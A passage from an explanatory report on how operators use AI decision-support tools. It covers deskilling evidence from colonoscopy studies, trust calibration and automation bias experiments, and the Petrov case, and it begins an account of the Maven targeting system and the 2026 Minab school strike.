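An explanation can still give an operator something to check. For the patient whose blood-pressure cuff was too small, it might list normal blood pressure as the main reason for the low sepsis score, and a nurse could measure again. But it would not show that the reading was wrong, that the training data contained few similar patients, or whether a treatment would help. Whether explanations help people rely on tools more sensibly is a separate question.

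Other interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity. *XNNTab* uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that translates this activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can then try to describe each feature by studying the cases that activate it. A developer might find, for example, that a lung-scan model reacts to a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A radiologist judging a single scan learns less, because a feature's description may not fit every case and does not show whether the diagnosis is right.

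Language models can also write out reasons for their advice, but these reasons are further output from the same model, not a record of the calculation that produced the advice. If a chatbot recommends a scan and cites a high white-cell count as its reason, a doctor can check the count in the patient's record and judge whether it justifies a scan. But the doctor cannot tell from the text alone whether the model would have recommended the scan without the high count.

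## How operators lose knowledge and skill

A doctor who cannot see how a tool reached its advice can still learn from experience when to believe it. Psychologists use the term *mental model* for a person's working idea of how a tool behaves and when it fails. Some operators never form a correct model, and others have one until an update changes the tool. Operators can also lose skill at the task itself, such as recognising sepsis without a score, because the tool now does that part. These three problems need different tests and remedies.

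| Problem | How to measure it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never had a correct model of the tool | Ask operators to predict, for new cases, what the tool will say and whether it will be wrong | Practice on cases where the tool fails |
| An update made a correct model out of date | Repeat that test after the update, using cases where the two versions differ | A briefing on those cases before the update |
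| Skill at the task has faded | Measure operators' work without the tool before it arrives and again later, alongside a similar group who never had it | Regular practice without the tool |

An update can do harm even if it makes the tool more accurate. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients and is wrong about all 100 who are on dialysis, but right about everyone else. The nurses know this, so they judge the dialysis patients themselves and get 90 of them right, which leaves the ward with 10 mistakes. An update then fixes the dialysis problem but makes the tool wrong about 50 other patients. If nobody tells the nurses, they will still make 10 mistakes about dialysis patients and will also accept the 50 new errors. The ward will then make 60 mistakes, even though the tool makes half as many as before.

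Operators also need to know their own limits, but those whose skills have faded may not notice the decline. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes awareness of one's own strengths and weaknesses among the mental models that grid, rail and air traffic operators need.

### The ironies of automation

Researchers worried about operators losing skill long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong and a person had to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including the rare emergencies. But operators used to prepare for emergencies by doing the routine work that is now automated.

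An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who now only watches may perform like a novice. When that operator has to take over, the plant is probably behaving strangely, so the job demands more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to understand the current situation. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift so they could see what the process was doing before taking over, whereas operators of the hydrogen tool described earlier have 200 seconds.

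Monitoring a system is a poor substitute for operating it. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarms failed. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's operators worked for more than an hour without knowing that their alarms had stopped working.

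Most of the paper concerns machines that act by themselves, but Bainbridge makes a similar point about machines that give advice. People who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge bases this argument on studies of plant operators, not on a test of any one tool. It implies that buyers may need to spend the most on training for the most reliable systems, because their operators rarely have to step in.

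### Pilots surprised by their automation

Much of the research on faulty mental models comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined pilots' experiences with the flight management system and ran an experiment on their understanding and awareness of it. This kind of system turned the aircraft near Cali towards the wrong beacon.

Researchers use the term *automation surprise* for cases where the automation does something other than what the crew expects. A common cause is mode confusion, in which pilots do not know which mode is active. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* quotes a researcher who compared this to a driver wrongly believing that the cruise control is off, but said it was ten times as complicated. According to the same article, a 2013 FAA report found that surprise played a part in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents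 it reviewed.

These percentages reflect more than faulty mental models, because a hidden sensor fault or a poor display can surprise a pilot who understands the system well. They also do not show that automation has made flying more dangerous, since a review of accidents leaves out those that automation prevented. In the FAA presentation *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems*, Abbott (2015) credits automated systems with significant safety improvements but warns that pilots may be reluctant to intervene.

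### The Polish colonoscopy study

Evidence of lost skill in medicine comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A detection tool marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

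Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the tool in place. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

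The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres without the tool. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly reflect unusually high detection in the first period. The average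 number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it lowers the unaided rate used for comparison. But a change in patients could produce the same pattern. An earlier randomised trial found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, so that fully skilled doctors would find adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, the tool should have raised the rate to about 27%, which is fairly close to the observed 25.3%.

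Even if the decline was real, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they were still getting practice because they did almost half of the later examinations without AI. A change of habit seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they had a detection tool.

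van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors may search each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining, which is harmful only if they can no longer cope when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not test whether attention moved in this way. In a reply printed with the letter, its researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions.

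### Later studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with an AI detection tool. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

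| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but those with the lowest detection rates did few of the examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, almost no lasting gain remained. The tool did not measurably harm either group, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible.

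The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the tool by the last period, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the tool is gone, which would fit a changed habit better than a lost skill.

A Japanese study had a setup closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched patients at one centre that had the tool in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without the tool did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved even in the rooms without it, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

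An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes this as a sign that doctors can learn from a tool, but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the tool. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the tool. The editorial wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, since all 19 were highly experienced.

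However, the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas without the tool than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain the gap, because this was not a randomised trial. The adenoma detection rate counts an examination the same whether it finds one tiny adenoma or a large one, so it could stay steady while doctors got worse at finding dangerous growths.

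Unlike the Polish study, the largest study had a comparison group. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received a tool, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. They describe the effect on doctors' own skill as undetermined.

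### The competence shadow

A tool may also narrow what people consider while they use it, even if their skill is intact. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes this argument about safety engineers, who list the ways a product could hurt someone. An AI-written list suggests which kinds of hazard count, and checking its entries takes time away from looking for missing ones. An engineer who thinks of a hazard the AI left out may doubt it and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

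Siddique gives each effect a number and multiplies them.

| Effect | Share of the engineer's ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The list frames the search | 80% |
| Checking replaces searching | 30% |
| The engineer drops hazards that the AI did not list | 70% |
| Managers allow less time | 60% |
| All four together | 10% |

In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who starts from the AI's list finds only about 9% of what the AI missed (10% of 85%), which brings the total to 68%. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, the total is 90%. The AI-first method would match the engineer alone only if the AI found about 84% of the hazards by itself. (The paper prints 74%, but its own formula gives 84%.)

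These results depend on assumed values, which Siddique says are illustrative and not measured in safety engineering. The 90% figure also leaves out the effect of the shorter schedule, although the paper says that time pressure affects the engineer's first draft too. Applying the same 60% factor lowers the engineer-first total to about 67%, no better than starting from the AI's list. With full time for both methods, the engineer-first total is 90% and the AI-first total is 70%. The model therefore supports protecting the engineer's time at least as much as it supports having the engineer draft first.

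The data Siddique cites come from other kinds of work. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, for example, AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. These data make the argument plausible but don't show how large the effect is among safety engineers. The effect also matters to operators, because a hazard that no engineer lists will probably be missing from operators' manuals and training.

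### Newcomers who always have the tool

Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed maritime professionals and students two simulated encounters between ships, with advice from an AI assistant. One respondent raised a similar concern about AI, writing that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". Another expected the assistant to give young officers confidence in choosing the safest action.

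Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. The researchers recruited participants through one maritime academy and its alumni, and used still images in which the assistant's advice was always correct. The survey therefore shows the hopes and fears of some experienced people, but does not measure whether junior officers' judgement is getting worse.

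Interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists suggest why newcomers could be at greater risk. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) found that doctors early in their careers relied most on the detection tool and often responded to every alert. Most of those late in their careers found it distracting and stopped using it. The doctors with the least unaided practice may therefore also get the least of it in future. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes a warning, from an editorial on the veterans' study, that a tool could hide trainees' weaknesses until someone takes it away. The Norwegian results do not settle whether newcomers are at greater risk, because even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

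### Learning from tools and practising without them

A tool can sometimes improve its users' own judgement, as the accurate algorithm did in the experiment with moving dots described earlier. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose designing tools to do this by explaining their advice, letting operators explore alternatives, asking operators to contribute their own ideas, or showing them patterns in their past decisions. They describe GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation. Their framework is a design proposal, and they report no data on how much operators learn.

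One remedy for fading skill is to practise without the tool. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off" periods and to separately audit doctors' results with and without AI. Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career doctors train both with and without AI.

Rotating between aided and unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish centres alternated between AI-on and AI-off days, and unaided detection still fell. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese centre, which had the tool in only half of its rooms. Feedback could help, since Bainbridge argued that people build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it worked. A hospital could record AI-off examinations, run the tool on the recordings afterwards, and show the doctors what they may have missed.

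If the tool works, doctors who practice without it on real patients will miss some adenomas they would have found with it. If AI raised the detection rate by 4.2 percentage points, as it did in the veterans' study, a clinic that did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without it would find adenomas in about four fewer patients.

Simulators avoid that drawback. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known failures. These recommendations also rest on argument rather than trials.

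A simulator can also correct a faulty mental model, because trainers can include cases where the tool is wrong. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to the working system, since operators would stop trusting it. Before an update, trainers could use the simulator to show operators the cases where the old and new versions disagree. The nurses in the earlier example would learn that they no longer needed to overrule the tool for dialysis patients, and they would see which other patients to check instead.

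## Trusting the tool too much or too little

A nurse who has practised on cases where a tool fails still has to decide, for each new patient, whether to follow its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person who trusts a tool expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's output. An air traffic controller may trust a tool but have no time to consult it, and a clerk with a long queue may follow a tool without trusting it much. A survey of doctors' trust in a tool therefore doesn't show how often they follow its advice.

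Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability for the case at hand. Over-trust exceeds that reliability, and under-trust falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both errors from automated controls. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

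Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the tool gave no alert, like the doctor who did not visit the patient missing from the list of ten. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

To calibrate their trust in a tool, users need to know more than its average accuracy. Lee and See use the word *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* for how far it attaches to particular functions of the tool. The nurses who knew that their tool failed on dialysis patients had this kind of detailed trust. Complexity makes it hard to learn where a tool fails, because an error may start several components before the one that displays the result, an update can change which patients the errors affect, and nobody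 can find a learned model's weak spots just by inspecting it.

Assaad and Williams argue that people who don't know how a tool produces its output tend to trust it completely or not at all. Training can correct this only if someone can describe how the tool performs in the situations where people will use it, which is unlikely for a tool that advises on going to war. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify independently.

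### When an operator makes the tool less accurate

Suppose a tool chooses between two options, such as "operate" and "wait", and is right in 90% of cases. The operator accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. Since there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The accuracy of the operator and tool together is therefore:

joint accuracy = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)

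| Operator | a | b | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Rejects a tenth of the advice at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Catches one error in five | 0.95 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| Catches three errors in five | 0.95 | 0.4 | 91.5% |
| Catches three errors in five, but is suspicious of right advice too | 0.8 | 0.4 | 78% |

The operator in the second row cannot tell good advice from bad. They accept 90% of the advice from a tool that is 90% accurate, so their trust looks well calibrated, but most of the advice they reject is good.

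If a tool is right 90% of the time, an operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject its wrong advice as its right advice to do better than the tool alone, because right advice is nine times as common. For a tool that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99. An operator who rejects 5% of that tool's right advice would reach only 95% accuracy, even after catching every error. Human review is therefore less able to improve accuracy as tools get better. It may still be worthwhile if it catches the most harmful errors, since this calculation counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary test equally. When there are more than two options, the operator and tool together are less accurate, because the operator can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong option.

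The formula also helps in judging definitions of over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several that researchers use. By one of them, people rely too much if they accept advice more often than the tool is right. The operator in the third row, who accepts 93.5% of the advice, relies too much by this definition. Accepting all of it would count as even greater over-reliance, yet the operator's decisions would be more accurate. Another definition compares how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they give up a wrong answer for right advice. This is more informative, but it requires a record of what people would have answered without the tool.

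### Experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, first without advice. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then judged ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they described the adviser.

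Participants least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29% at middling familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more. However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants who had done badly in the practice rounds also switched more often after AI advice, which may have been sensible.

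Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the comparison group 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

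Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice in 44% to 45% of all trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which they would have received any AI advice. The count of rejections therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

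### People, tools and the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 below either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

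The same researchers had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. The combination scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

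One set of experiments in that analysis used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the formula, because a bird expert can reject wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice. If it is true, it is a problem for buyers of decision support, because a tool can help most where it outperforms its operators, and those operators may be the least able to catch its mistakes.

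These averages cover very different tasks and are weak evidence about any one tool. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the close agreement with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, makes the main result more credible.

### Clinicians and advice from language models

In a 2024 randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI did improve diagnosis, whether it gave the first or second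 opinion. Physicians working with the AI still did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Such averages mix the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an up-to-date language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures both effects. In that study, 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, they adopted the right answer 64% of the time. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about 35% of the time.

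Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate the harm the advice causes, because a difficult case may mislead both the person and the tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI tool that was not a language model. The tool's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

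An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much greater harm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

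The two studies differ in many ways, including their tasks, designs and error rates. Dratsch and colleagues made all the early suggestions correct and 30% of the later ones wrong, whereas the pathology tool was wrong 2% of the time. A perfect start may itself encourage over-trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

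Most of the trials of language models used written cases with all the information laid out in advance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that doctors in a real consultation are still gathering information when the advice arrives. The trials therefore give only a rough idea of how often wrong advice will mislead doctors at work.

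### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation should help operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If it only makes all the advice more convincing, operators will accept more of both. Citations seem to have had this effect in the study of 46 physicians. When the model's answer had a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong at first adopted right advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. But physicians who had been right at first resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

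Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose physicians are right 70.8% of the time, their errors are independent of the model's, and citations cause the whole change. If the model is right 90% of the time, citations would raise the physicians' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, because the model would be right when physicians are wrong much more often than the reverse. If drift reduced the model's accuracy to 60%, the same citations would lower the physicians' accuracy by about 9 points.

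Other evidence on explanations is mixed. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. In their 2026 analysis, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Explanations may help with some tasks, but the evidence does not justify treating them as a general safeguard against over-trust.

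Displaying the tool's confidence is another attempt to show operators where it may fail, but the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of this either. The display could raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well operators judge the cases where the tool is unsure. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time overall. It marks 80% of its answers as "sure" and is right in 97% of those, but in only 62% of the rest. An operator who accepts the "sure" answers and judges the other cases alone would reach 92.6% accuracy overall if right in 75% of those other cases. If they are also hard for people and the operator gets only 55% right, overall accuracy falls to 88.6%, below the tool's own 90%.

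A hospital should therefore test its staff on the cases where the tool is unsure before telling them to take over those cases. The format of the tool's output also matters. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), some of the emergency physicians interviewed found a probability or a label such as "medium risk" hard to interpret without a recommendation.

### Making operators judge first

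Designers can also hide the advice until the operator has given a first answer. This keeps the operator's first opinion independent and creates a record of how accurate the operator is without help. But Mastrianni and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that hiding the advice can make people accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful.

For the tool that is right 90% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in a lowers joint accuracy nine times as much as the same drop in b raises it. If judging first lowered a from 0.95 to 0.85 and b from 0.8 to 0.7, joint accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 79.5%. Judging first makes more sense when the tool is less accurate, or when a second person examines the disagreements, as in the simulations by Berger and colleagues described earlier.

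Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments in which hurried people tended to stay with whatever came first, whether the tool's prediction or their own answer. In one, people who saw a risk prediction at the start moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, people who first gave their own answer were more willing to change it when they had more time. In a third experiment, also under time pressure, showing advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy. None of the participants in these experiments were experts in the tasks.

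The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues involved clinicians, and AI helped whether they made their own judgment before or after seeing its advice. So there is no good reason to require operators to judge first in every setting. A radiologist with ten minutes could easily do so, but a pilot with 35 seconds to avoid a collision would not have time.

### Information without a recommendation

If people defer too readily to a tool's recommendations, the tool could instead only organise the evidence. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems. Each handled 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings as they would arrive in an emergency room, and the clinicians had to answer within 30 seconds after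 the report ended.

Participants had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a recommendation about each treatment at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the tool and made 3 of its 12 recommendations wrong. They analysed 816 decisions after excluding one participant who had technical problems.

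| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions were more likely. Only the full display was significantly better than no AI. About 56% of final answers were correct without AI, and 64% to 68% were correct with the full display, depending on whether the clinician answered before or after the end of the report. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

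Information alone may still help, because the confidence interval for its effect includes a fairly large benefit and the two displays did not differ significantly. The experiment also tested only one way of organising information.

The recommendations also had less direct influence than the table suggests. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the tool had a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and a right answer to a wrong one twice after seeing a wrong recommendation. Whether the recommendation was correct had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy, although one would expect correct recommendations to help more than wrong ones if the benefit came mainly from following the advice. Some clinicians said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop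 and think, which could help even when the recommendation was wrong.

Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. Some considered them too crude for such decisions, and others did not trust a tool whose training they knew nothing about. The researchers had deliberately withheld the tool's accuracy and the details of its development, so the clinicians had little basis for judging how far to trust it. A hospital that buys a real tool can give its staff this information.

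Organising information does not guarantee better decisions in other settings either. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with an ordinary dashboard of charts in an experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers. The chatbot reduced mental effort and saved time on simple tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks became more complex, and neither format was consistently more accurate. A dashboard keeps the figures in view, so a person can compare several without asking for each one.

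### Petrov and the missile warning

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. People often cite the case as a reason to keep humans in charge of such decisions. Petrov's low trust in the system was also well calibrated, because attacks are so rare that the base-rate problem described earlier for medical alerts becomes extreme.

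As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 nights without an attack. The system would be right on 99.9% of nights, but when it raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only about 1%. Even if the alarm were much more likely to be true, an officer could reasonably demand independent evidence, because a mistaken nuclear strike cannot be undone.

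Petrov's success does not show that officers should always disbelieve such warnings. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have made the same decision that night, and would have been right every time until a real attack. Other military cases involve both too much trust and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and partly because of a practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

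To evaluate a rule for trusting warnings, we need to know how often officers accept true warnings (*a* in the formula) and how often they accept false ones (*b*). Petrov's decision is a single observation about *b* and provides no information about *a*. Early-warning crews have never faced a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody has been able to measure *a* outside exercises.

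## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

Officers who choose targets for air strikes may act on a tool's output hundreds of times a day, whereas early-warning crews almost never act on an alarm. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System. One of the places they hit was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

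### What Maven takes in and what people approve

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military intelligence. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is the project's main software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how it works.

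The software combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. A large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, answers questions in ordinary language and searches thousands of detections for patterns.

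People therefore approve the output twice, when analysts validate the labels that the models put on objects and when a user orders the strike. As CSIS describes them, neither approval includes checking that an old record about a building is still true. That check matters for fixed sites because their coordinates may come from an intelligence database rather than from a yellow box on live video.

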